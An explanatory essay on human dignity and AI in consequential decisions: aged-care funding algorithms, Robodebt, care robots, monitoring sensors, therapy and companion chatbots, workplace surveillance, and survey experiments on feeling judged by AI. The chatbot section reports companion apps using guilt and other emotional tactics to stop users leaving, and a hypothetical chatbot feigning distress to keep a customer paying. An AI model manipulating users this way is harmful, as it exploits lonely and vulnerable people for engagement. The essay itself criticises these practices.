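# AI and Human Dignity: How AI Can Support or Harm It, and Which Tasks to Reserve for Humans

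## What do "human dignity" and "leaving a decision to AI" mean?

Human dignity is the worth that people have simply because they are human. Since the Second World War, it has been the declared foundation of human rights in the Universal Declaration of 1948 and many national constitutions, and it also appears in laws and guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI). The debate about AI and dignity mainly concerns consequential decisions, meaning those that change a person's rights, liberty, health, income or opportunities. Welfare agencies, employers, hospitals, courts and armies use software to prepare such decisions and sometimes to make them. This software can bring people help or fair treatment, but it can also humiliate or exclude them. People disagree about whether humans should keep making some of these decisions even when a machine would be just as accurate.

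Graham Crossan, an 80-year-old man in Melbourne with advanced motor neurone disease, cannot walk, eat or speak independently and needs a ventilator to breathe. Australia's aged-care system refused him extra money for home care because of an algorithm's result, according to HelloCare's *Algorithm denies Melbourne man with MND critical home care funding* (2026). An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Algorithms then set a funding level and a place in the queue, and the assessor may not change either, even if it looks clinically wrong, as SocialMag explained in *Aide à domicile* (2026). The eight funding levels range from about 10,700 to about 78,100 Australian dollars a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

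In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the health department had run the system unreasonably. The inquiry did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound, so it does not show how often a human assessor would have done better. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, said older Australians "should not be reduced to a score generated by a computer", in a statement that appears in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. She added that technology must never replace professional judgement. Her first objection concerns dignity and her second concerns delegation, which means letting a system's output settle a matter, formally or in practice. Delegation does not require advanced technology. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment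 System* describes a rules-based algorithm, which follows fixed instructions and is not a model trained on data.

### Three senses of dignity

Much confusion comes from using the word "dignity" for several things. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) distinguishes these meanings in a way that is useful even to readers who do not share his theology.

Inherent dignity is the worth every human being has simply by being human. Leo XIV calls it ontological dignity and grounds it in God's love. Social dignity is the degree to which a person's treatment and living conditions match that worth. The sense of dignity, which Leo XIV calls existential dignity, is a person's perception of their worth and of being respected. He also mentions moral dignity, the quality of a person's choices, but this kind has little bearing on what institutions do with AI.

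All of these except inherent dignity can rise or fall. Social dignity and the sense of dignity depend on things other people can change, such as the care a man receives or the way an official speaks to him. Inherent dignity depends only on being human, so no refusal, insult or wrong score can reduce it. If the algorithm gave Crossan too little care, his living conditions fell short of his worth and his sense of dignity may have suffered, but his worth did not change.

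The political theorist Colin Bird finds this picture self-defeating. According to Law & Liberty, he thinks that if mistreatment leaves dignity intact, politics has nothing to lose. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) criticize the concept of dignity in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, but they offer a more charitable reading. They suggest that people who denounce a violation of dignity most likely mean that someone acted as if the victim had none. Similarly, an unlawful police search is wrong precisely because the owner of the house still has a right to privacy. Bird misses the real losses, which are to social dignity and the sense of dignity.

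### What four accounts of dignity would forbid

Immanuel Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has dignity and no equivalent, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means to some goal. This rule still lets people use each other in ways both can agree to, as a clinic and its patients do. Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, tie the rule to consent, arguing that no one could rationally agree to be treated as a mere means or a mere thing. A company would break the rule if its companion chatbot feigned distress to keep a lonely customer paying, because the trick works only if the customer does not see through it. Scoring an application for care does not necessarily break the rule.

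Hanna and Kazim ground dignity in certain mental capacities. They accept the implication that human beings who never had the neurological basis for those capacities, or have permanently lost it, lack dignity. The Universal Declaration instead attributes inherent dignity to "all members of the human family". The choice between these positions affects the care of people with the most severe brain damage.

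Stephen Darwall's 1977 article *Two Kinds of Respect* separates the esteem people earn by merit from recognition respect, which is owed to anyone for being a person. Showing recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. An employer who rates a warehouse worker poorly still owes her this respect, and so should not dismiss her over a productivity score without considering any reply she offers. Some philosophers argue that a machine cannot give such respect.

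Martha Nussbaum begins with what people are actually able to do and be. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with others. She holds that a society owes everyone a threshold level of each, because a life below the threshold is not worthy of human dignity. An agency that followed her view could not use a tool that leaves a disabled man without enough help to wash or leave the house, even if the tool scored everyone consistently. A machine that allocated care well would largely satisfy her test, which is mainly about how people end up able to live.

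German constitutional law has the most developed legal concept of human dignity. Article 1 of the Basic Law makes dignity inviolable, and the Federal Constitutional Court interprets it using the "object formula", which the jurist Günter Dürig developed in the 1950s and which forbids the state to turn a human being into a mere object of its action. In 1969 the Court allowed an official household survey but held that the state may not forcibly register and catalogue a person's whole personality, as if taking stock of a thing. An authority that merged health, police, tax and social-media records into one compulsory profile of each citizen would conflict with that ruling. A year later the Court conceded that the formula can give only general guidance, since the law makes people the objects of official measures every day.

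### The objection that dignity is too vague

Critics think this concession applies to the whole concept. In 2003, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin published "Dignity is a useless concept" in the *British Medical Journal*. According to *Reconsidering Human Dignity in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Ng, 2025), the charge is that the word "dignity" means nothing beyond respect for persons and their autonomy.

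Rueda and colleagues make the same criticism of the term's use in discussions of AI. They note that the European Union's AI Act uses it six times without defining it. Campaigners and scholars have invoked dignity both for and against care robots for the elderly. Sex robots might honour the sexual life of people with disabilities while offending the dignity of women. In their view, "dignity" is at worst a slogan that ends the argument. Often it replaces a more concrete reason, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, and the speaker would do better to give that reason.

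Their examples show more than one problem. Much of the disagreement over care robots may come from people using "dignity" in different senses. A robot that lets an old man wash in private can protect his sense of dignity even as the loss of human visits lowers his social dignity. Clearer definitions help with that disagreement but not with the one over sex robots, where two groups' interests conflict and someone has to decide between them. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that other ethical principles can arguably be used in contradictory ways too.

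Brian Patrick Green (2025), in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, replies that complexity is a reason to define a word rather than abandon it. He adds that an idea with Western and Christian origins can still become universal, and that dignity serves a political purpose in human rights law, preventing atrocities, which philosophical complaints about ambiguity do not address. These are fair points against anyone who wants to abolish the term, but Rueda and colleagues ask only for an end to its unspecific use, so part of Green's reply does not apply to them.

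Green also argues that critics who attack dignity rely on it for their own right to speak. Hanna and Kazim similarly ask whether a sceptic could rationally consent to being beheaded merely because of his skin colour. He could not, and they conclude that he has already appealed to his own dignity. Macklin could reply that killing him would violate his autonomy and equal standing, and that she does not need the word "dignity" to explain why it is wrong. The exchange shows that almost everyone accepts the prohibition on such killing, but not that "dignity" explains it best.

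Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, give a better answer to Macklin. They compare dignity with socioeconomic status, which income, education and occupation all help to form, though none of them can substitute for it. Autonomy, equality and fairness relate to dignity in the same way, and a system might score well on one and badly on another. They ask writers to name the type of dignity they mean, to say whether they are describing a designer's intention or a user's experience, and to measure dignity with tested questionnaires. They also accept that dignity will sometimes rank below other goals, such as scientific discovery. Stahl, Schroeder and Rodrigues (2023), in *Dignity*, give it a stronger role in extreme violations such as torture, where they argue that it makes sense for defenders of human rights to let dignity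 take precedence over other values.

### Degrees of delegation

"Leaving a decision to AI" is nearly as ambiguous as "dignity". A scale of four degrees describes many disputes better than the common distinction between systems that replace human decisions and systems that support them, because those disputes concern cases in between. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) uses the two-way distinction.

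| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | A person decides and treats the output as one piece of information | A police officer consults a reoffending score before choosing what to do with a suspect |
| AI decides subject to approval | The output becomes the decision unless a person rejects it first | An official checks a system's finding that a family does not qualify for food aid |
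| AI decides subject to appeal | The output takes effect, and a person looks at it only if someone objects | The Australian tool sets a funding level for home care |
| AI decides alone | The output takes effect and nobody re-examines it | A website's filter deletes posts and offers no way to complain |

How much of a decision is left to AI can differ on paper and in practice. The Pulitzer Center reports that in the Indian state of Telangana, officials who checked applicants for food aid could accept an algorithm's prediction or give reasons and evidence for rejecting it. Officials formally had to approve the prediction, but disagreeing took much more effort than agreeing. The system confused Bismillah Bee's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name, and the authorities accepted the mistake. People who review a machine's output are also prone to automation bias, the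 tendency to accept that output without enough checking.

Australia's system works less like its description on paper. According to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), human "delegates" decide each person's classification, but must use criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules. The officials have the legal power to decide, but no freedom to reach a different result. The remaining recourse is to appeal, and Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold.

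The proposed remedies also differ in degree. The Ombudsman wants a law that lets assessors override the algorithm, so a person would approve the result before it became a decision. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). That would strengthen the appeal, but the algorithm's result would still stand until someone objected.

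### Human review, oversight and the right to a human decision

Human review means that a person with authority to change an individual AI decision re-examines it. A clerk who can only explain the decision is not providing human review. Human oversight means that people monitor a system in operation and are able to correct or stop it. An oversight team may catch a fault that affects thousands of applicants without ever opening an individual applicant's file. A reserved task is one that people must keep for themselves, however well a machine performs it.

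*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues on the basis of dignity that humans should keep "final say or review" over credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and essential services. Final say means that a person makes the decision before it takes effect, whereas review may come months after a refusal, which is a long time for someone with a progressive disease.

Many governments have endorsed a right to a human decision, among them those of Canada, China, the United States and Uruguay, along with the European Union and the African Union. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, finds three main forms of it:

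- a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer
- a right to opt out of the AI decision in favour of a human decision-maker
- a right to have machines excluded entirely from certain kinds of decision

Under a right to contest, Crossan would receive the algorithm's answer and could then take it to someone with the power to change it. An opt-out would let him ask at the start for a person to set his funding level, while the algorithm still set it for other applicants. Exclusion would reserve the classification of care needs for humans in every case, including for applicants who trust the software more than the assessor.

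Proposals often combine the forms. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, lists a right to demand review by a person and a right to choose contact with a human over a robot, though competing legitimate grounds may override the second right. European data-protection law refers to a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one reached without meaningful human involvement. Huq observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right.

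*The right to human decision* points out that the boundary between a human decision and an AI decision is unclear. For the Australian tool, experts estimated how much support people who gave particular answers would need, and the algorithm is based on their scores. An assessor collects an applicant's answers, and an official issues the approval. People take part at every stage, but none of them is allowed to look at an applicant's condition and choose a different funding level.

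## How can the same AI application both support and harm dignity?

An AI application usually changes what help a person receives, who gives it, who watches them and whom they can argue with. Some of these changes may raise the person's social dignity while others lower it. This happens with care robots, therapy or companion chatbots, data matching in welfare offices and software that measures people at work.

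### Care robots and monitoring systems

Human care is not always dignified. Amanda Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, describes a British care-home resident with Alzheimer's disease whose daughter hid a camera in her room. It recorded staff pulling her about roughly and washing her without speaking to her. Sharkey also mentions a man with dementia who had 106 different carers in the last year of his life. His wife said that having so many strangers care for him violated his right to dignity.

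Assistive robots can reduce such dependence. Sharkey describes My Spoon, a Japanese robot that lets people with limited control of their movements feed themselves, and a bathtub that washes the bather. Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, analysed interviews with 67 older people, relatives and professional carers in Switzerland. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than a succession of carers, because she disliked so many people seeing her in that state. A relative observed that men with advanced dementia can still feel ashamed when women wash them. A robot can protect the sense of dignity in these situations because it spares people from being looked at or judged by another person.

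These opinions were about imagined help, including the woman's comparison of the two baths. The interviewers used Pepper, a humanoid robot that talks and gestures, as their example. Several people in the same group called Pepper cold. Most would accept a robot as a servant that brings food or does the laundry, but did not want it to replace human care.

The absence of a person can also do harm. *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) points out that many frail older people have regular contact only with the staff who wash and dress them or clean their rooms. When a woman tells a cleaner where she wants her armchair, another person gives weight to her wish. Sparrow and Sparrow think she needs this recognition to experience the decision as her own. A robot could put the chair in the same place without giving her any recognition.

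The effect of care robots on dignity depends heavily on what happens to the staff. Robots might let the same number of workers give better care, or let fewer workers look after the same number of residents. Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that managers would inevitably cut staff, since wages are their largest cost. Evidence from Japan counts against this. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found that homes with more robots employed more care workers and kept them longer, and that workers put more effort into tasks that need a human touch. In a summary for the Cato Institute, which draws on surveys from 2020 and 2022, they report that homes had 7.7 monitoring robots on average, and that doubling this number was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses. Staff also used restraints less, and fewer residents had bed sores, but robots that help residents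 move around were associated with more falls.

These findings are associations, and homes that were already expanding may have bought more robots. Japan also has a severe shortage of care workers, so care-home managers there had a strong reason to keep their staff. Managers under pressure to cut costs might behave as Sparrow and Sparrow expected.

Robots can also humiliate people by how they handle them physically. Sharkey's examples are a robot that moves someone without permission, as if she were an object, and one that carries her like a baby. A robot that waited for her agreement could lift her without humiliating her. But a user may find it exhausting to command every movement. *Control Without Control* (2026) examines how people can keep a sense of control when an assistive robot acts on their indirect cues and decides when and how to act.

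Feeding robots raise a related problem because meals are also social occasions. Someone who no longer needs a carer to hold the spoon may find it easier to eat with friends, or may eat alone because nobody has to come. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), researchers have mostly aimed for independence, working on picking up food and moving it to the mouth. There is little evidence from ordinary homes. One project consulted 21 disabled people and then tried a feeding robot at home for five days with two co-researchers.

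Monitoring can make a person safer while damaging their sense of dignity. Huskic Beslic, Gillsjö and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing facilities*, interviewed 17 residents of Swedish care homes who had a ceiling sensor with a camera. The sensor alerts staff to a fall even if the resident cannot press a button. Staff can also view the room on their phones, with the image blurred or clear depending on the resident's privacy settings. One resident sometimes walked to the bathroom without a walker, knowing that help would come after a fall. Another compared the home to a prison. A third experienced both effects, valuing the fall alarm but calling the constant monitoring an invasion of privacy.

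A sensor can increase privacy in one way and reduce it in another. In *Experiences With an In-Bed Real-Time Motion Monitoring System on a Geriatric Ward*, nurses could close bedroom doors more often because a bed sensor alerted them when a patient moved. But one patient who kept trying to reach the toilet alone complained that "the spy" had given the attempt away again. In *I had eyes on me to help me*, a woman with mild cognitive impairment felt safer with a sensor in her home because it was as if somebody was watching over her. Other participants stopped walking around undressed, although the sensor captured only silhouettes.

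This research often relies on other people to say what people with dementia value. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* reviewed 31 articles, 20 of which described residents' values. Of those 20, 17 relied at least partly on what staff, relatives, managers or developers said about the residents.

Telepresence robots, which are video screens on wheels, can bring people together. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 of them in five Canadian care homes. Relatives could start a call and drive the robot around the room from their own homes. When a resident with dementia wanted to share a sunset, her daughter steered the robot to the window and they watched it together. The resident did not have to do anything to receive a call, so someone who cannot manage a phone could still use the robot. But a resident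 who did not want to be seen that day might have found the same feature intrusive.

Residents also reacted differently to the end of the project. One, who had liked seeing people through the robot, described losing it as a friend leaving. Another did not mind, since he had a phone beside his bed and was used to it. *"Oh, Dignity too?" Said the Robot* (Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga, 2020) lists dependency among the long-term harms of care robots. The Canadian residents' reactions suggest that this harm depends partly on whether people have another way to get what the robot gave them.

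### Companion and therapy chatbots

Other machines offer company themselves. The best-known companion robot in elder care is Paro, a furry seal that moves and blinks when stroked. Sharkey retells a story from its designer, Takanori Shibata, about a woman with dementia who had not spoken for more than a year. She pulled the seal towards her, stroked it and began to talk about the animals on the farm where she grew up. *The Paro seal robot*, by Sharkey and Wood, also discusses the objections that Paro deceives vulnerable people and treats them like infants.

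Sparrow and Sparrow make the deception argument in detail. Most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. Robots cannot love anyone, so a person who feels loved by a robot is mistaken. Deliberately causing that mistake, even to make the person happy, treats them as an object to manipulate, which Kant's rule forbids. Sharkey replies that people can knowingly play along with an illusion, although she accepts that someone with dementia may not understand what the robot is. For users who are not deceived, Sparrow and Sparrow had compared the benefit to an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact.

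Therapy chatbots cast doubt on that comparison, since they seem able to help people who know they are writing to software. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The treatment group received daily prompts to use the chatbot for four weeks and could use it without prompts for another four.

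Symptoms improved significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups, at four and eight weeks. Among participants with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points in the first four weeks, compared with 2.6 on the waiting list. On average, participants sent 260 messages and used Therabot for just over six hours. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that they also trusted it to a comparable degree.

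For someone who cannot afford a therapist or is too ashamed to see one, this could be a gain in social dignity. However, the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it does not show whether the chatbot is as good as a human therapist, or whether another kind of regular attention would have worked equally well. Staff also had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns, such as messages about suicide, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including medical advice. The successful treatment was therefore a supervised chatbot, and a company that sold it without supervision would be offering something the trial did not test.

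Most companion apps are further from the trial's conditions. Therabot's developers warned that such chatbots can be very engaging but are not trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms (*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

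The evidence about how some of these products are designed is stronger. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these tactics prolonged conversations mostly because people became curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. Such tactics, including guilt, can work even on users who know that the chatbot is not human.

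Leo XIV accepts that simulated advice and empathy can sometimes help, but worries that people without close relationships may gradually lose the desire to form them. He thinks this may be a greater danger than confusion about what the chatbot is. A therapy chatbot can counter that loss by helping a patient return to work or see friends, after which the patient needs it less. A company that earns money from continued use has a reason to prefer that the patient stay dependent on it. The same warm, patient style can serve either purpose. Illinois has restricted AI therapy by law, but a companion app that doesn't claim to treat anyone can create the same dependence.

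### Welfare data matching

Governments can use data matching to give people money they would otherwise miss. Many people who qualify for benefits never claim them because they do not know about them, cannot manage the forms or feel ashamed to ask. In England and Wales, the Warm Home Discount takes £150 off the electricity bills of poorer households. Officials compare benefit records with energy companies' customer records, so most eligible households receive the discount without applying. An old woman on a small pension does not have to prove her poverty to a stranger. If the match misses her, she goes without the £150 until someone corrects the mistake, which is serious, but she is no worse off than before.

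From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used data matching to demand money from people on benefits. Benefit payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave their income for a whole year or a long period of employment. The welfare agency divided the total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

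Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and lives on benefits for the other half. His annual income of $26,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, is $1,000 a fortnight. He therefore appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight he was on benefits, even though he correctly reported earning nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

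Before Robodebt, the agency's staff checked such discrepancies by obtaining payslips or asking employers, which limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the agency sent as many as 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to disprove the discrepancies, sometimes with payslips several years old. If recipients did not reply or could not find the evidence, the agency generally used the average to calculate a debt.

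The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay 112 million dollars in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

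Robodebt harmed people's social dignity by taking money they needed and making them prove their innocence. It also harmed their sense of dignity, since many felt that the government regarded them as cheats. These harms arose because the agency treated a difference between two records as proof of a debt, not because it matched data. Such a difference is a good reason to ask a question, and a government may fairly recover money it has overpaid. But the government had introduced the scheme to save money and had already counted on the savings in its budget, which encouraged the agency to treat differences as proof. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials also wrongly treated families as fraudsters.

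Officials could also have run the British scheme badly, for example by refusing to consider anyone the computer had missed. But mistakes in giving a discount do less harm than mistakes in collecting a debt. An agency that demands money therefore needs better evidence than one that offers it, even when both use the same records.

### Performance data at work

A system that protects one person can also monitor another, and people can use its data for other purposes. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, professional carers said that sensors meant to keep older clients safe at home made them feel mistrusted, because the data could show whether the carers were where they were supposed to be. A relative feared that insurers would use the same data to raise premiums.

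Employers can use records of workers' performance to teach. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, and suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. It increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by much more among inexperienced agents. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. An agent who learns to handle angry customers gains skill and is treated better by customers.

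The same kinds of records can support discipline. Amazon's warehouse scanners record when a worker handles each item and how long the gaps between items are. In 2019 *The Verge* published documents showing that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people in roughly a year from one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity. The system could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, although Amazon said that supervisors could override it. A gap may mean that a worker was lazy, but it may also mean that she was ill, helping a colleague or walking to a distant toilet. The employer cannot tell which from the record alone, so it has to ask her.

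In a case against Amazon's French warehouses, the French data-protection authority distinguished monitoring that could help workers from monitoring that was excessive. The company's indicators flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last, and scanners that were idle for ten minutes or more. The authority accepted that a supervisor might need live data to notice and help someone who was struggling, but not that the supervisor needed every detail of the worker's performance over the previous month, when weekly summaries would do. In December 2023 it fined the company 32 million euros, a decision Amazon strongly disagreed with.

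Workers' reactions to monitoring depend on its purpose as well as its amount. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found that people generally felt less autonomous when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did. In one experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person analysed their calls. When the purpose was to help them improve, the algorithm no longer seemed to threaten their autonomy more than a person would. Real employees, however, might doubt that purpose if their employer could later use the same recordings to dismiss them.

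*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined results from 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. It did find a small increase in stress. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored them openly and less invasively. An employer who calls constant surveillance a regrettable necessity should therefore have to show that it works.

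### The conditions that decide between support and harm

Five factors recur in these cases: whether people consent, whose purpose the application serves, what it replaces, whether a human alternative remains, and whether people can object. None is enough on its own to determine whether an application supports or harms dignity.

People often consent to monitoring when they have little choice. The Swedish residents signed a form when they moved in, and could choose a fall alarm, an alert when they left their bed, or observation by camera. But residents said they would not have accepted a camera in their former homes, and one had moved only because they could no longer get around. Sharkey, following Nussbaum, warns that people in restricted circumstances may learn to accept and even prefer them, so a resident who has stopped noticing the camera may be content or may have given up hoping for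 anything else.

Consent is also less important for some applications than for others. Few people would feel insulted if an agency checked its records and reduced their heating bill without asking first. They have much more reason to want a say in whether a machine watches them undress, lifts them out of bed or acts as if it misses them. Some people cannot consent at all. Sharkey discusses a robot that stops a person with dementia from leaving the house at night. This restricts the person's freedom, but it might let them stay in their own home instead of moving to an institution where they would have even less freedom. The case for the robot then depends on whose interests it serves and what would happen without it.

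How much a stated preference proves depends on the alternatives people are offered. One Swiss relative told Mihailov and Wangmo that, in a care crisis, people might be very happy to have care from a robot rather than no care. That preference is reasonable, but Sparrow and Sparrow argue that researchers should also offer people the options of more expensive human care or fewer hours of human care. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of the people who would use the robots hears from supporters and critics, discusses the matter at length and then votes. They expected the group to reject robots for most care roles. The Swiss interviews suggest that support would vary by task, and would be higher for help in the shower than for conversation.

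A human alternative also protects people after they have chosen a machine. A patient who uses a chatbot is better off if they can switch to a therapist than if their clinic has dismissed its therapists. But a human alternative does not help much if the human is cruel or hurried, and the woman who wanted a robot to bathe her already had human carers. For intimate tasks, respecting people may require offering them a machine as well as a person.

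People also need to be able to object and have someone listen. One Swedish resident described staff coming in to say that the resident had set off the alarm. The resident denied it, and the staff replied that they could see it on the system. Residents did press the oversensitive button without noticing, so the staff may well have been right, but the resident was still upset that a machine's record counted for more than a resident's word. Robodebt did something similar with debts on a national scale. In both cases, it would have helped to treat both the record and the person's account as evidence.

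An organization's purpose is perhaps the best guide to what it will do when these conditions conflict. A care home that installs sensors to keep residents safe has a reason to let residents switch them off when visitors come. One Swedish resident learned to do this after visiting grandchildren's jumping kept bringing staff to the door. A home that installs sensors to run the night shift with fewer staff has less reason to allow it. But even a manager who wants to protect residents may watch them far more than they would like.

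### Is AI a neutral tool?

If purpose matters so much, perhaps AI is a neutral tool and only its users deserve praise or blame. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends this view of all technology. He argues that artefacts, unlike people, have no values, and that nobody can point to a value inside an object as they can to its parts. Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* argues the opposite, that the design of a technology can itself settle questions of power between people.

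Leo XIV applies a similar argument to AI. He holds that every technical tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimize, and how to classify people. A system that treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes people with no way to appeal, contradicts human dignity before anyone decides how to use it, so telling users to behave well is not enough.

The neutral view fits some of the evidence. The time a worker scanned a parcel is just a fact, which an employer may use to help her or to dismiss her. Tax records can show that a person has received too much or too little. Some residents found the Swedish sensor reassuring and others found it oppressive, although they all had the same model on the same kind of ceiling.

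It fits Robodebt less well. The averaging formula assumes that people earn the same amount all year, so it produces false debts much more often for people with irregular work than for people with steady jobs. A kind official who trusted the result would have demanded the same false debts as a harsh one. The people who wrote the formula could cause this harm just by treating steady employment as normal and not asking what would happen to everyone else, even if they had nothing against casual workers. The design of the companion apps' farewell messages also reflects a judgement that a user's wish to leave matters less than the time she spends on the app.

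These values do belong to the designers and not to the software, as Pitt could reply, but that does not support the practical conclusion that only users are responsible. Leo XIV wants responsibility to be clear at every stage, from designing a system to relying on it for decisions. An official who could have checked a debt but did not shares the blame with the person who chose the formula.

Design also limits what users can consent to. In *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow argues that even when older people choose robots, other people's design decisions may have shaped their options. The residents in Sweden could ask for a blurred image because the manufacturer offered that option. Several also wanted a light to show when someone was looking through the camera, but the system had none.

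## How do people experience being judged by AI?

People generally feel less respected when AI makes a decision about them than when a person does. But the outcome often matters at least as much as who decides, and some people would rather have AI decide because they expect a person to be prejudiced or look down on them.

### Experiments on work and medicine

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, taken them off an overbooked flight or frozen their bank account. One participant objected that the system reduced a man to a percentage and ignored his actual ability. Another said there was no sense of negotiation, and a third called the computer rude. But one found it hard to call a decision fair or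 unfair when a computer had simply done what it was told.

These interviews show what can upset people, but not whether a human decision would have upset them less, because the study included only unfavorable decisions made by a computer.

*AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, 2022) compared how people respond to decisions made by AI and by humans. The researchers asked 446 North American workers to imagine working for a fictional company. Each worker read up to three short stories in which either a manager or an "AI algorithm" used data about them to decide on hiring, training, bonuses, work allocation, promotion or dismissal. The researchers kept the data the same whoever decided, and varied whether the result was good or bad for the employee. *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) used the same method to study medical decisions,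 with 478 people. Three stories were about diagnosing an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer, and two were about allocating a kidney or a ventilator.

After each story, participants answered questions such as whether the decider had treated them with dignity and whether it had treated them as an object. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Respectful treatment: human | Respectful treatment: AI | Treated as an object: human | Treated as an object: AI |
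|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, favourable | 3.88 | 3.29 | 2.53 | 3.42 |
| Work, unfavourable | 3.06 | 2.92 | 3.05 | 3.62 |
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis made | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

In all six situations, participants felt more like objects when AI made the decision than when a person did. Their ratings of how respectfully they were treated were less consistent. These ratings showed no statistically significant difference between AI and human decision-makers when the decision at work was unfavourable, or when it was about a kidney or ventilator. At work, participants felt that an AI system that gave them good news treated them more respectfully than a manager who gave them bad news, but they still felt more like objects with the AI system.

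The participants' written comments may explain why the two measures diverge. In about 13 percent of their points about AI decisions at work, they said the decision-maker was neither respectful nor disrespectful, or neither fair nor unfair, often because they thought a machine could not be either. Someone who thinks this might choose the middle of the respect scale and still feel treated like an object.

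In the work study, who or what made the decision and the outcome together explained about 18 percent of the variation in both ratings. In the medical study, those two factors and the type of decision together explained about 7 percent of the variation in respectful treatment and 12 percent in feeling like an object. Most of the differences between participants therefore had other causes.

Formosa and colleagues conclude that who decides matters more than the outcome in diagnosis, while the outcome matters more in allocating resources. The finding about resources is easy to believe, since a patient who needs a ventilator cares above all about getting one. The finding about diagnosis is less certain because the researchers counted a diagnosis as a good outcome, reasoning that it explains the patient's symptoms. Many people would call a diagnosis of skin cancer bad news, and one participant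 thought the decision was fair because it meant not having the disease. If people disagreed about which result was good, the outcome would seem to matter less in diagnosis than it did.

### Do the findings hold for current AI?

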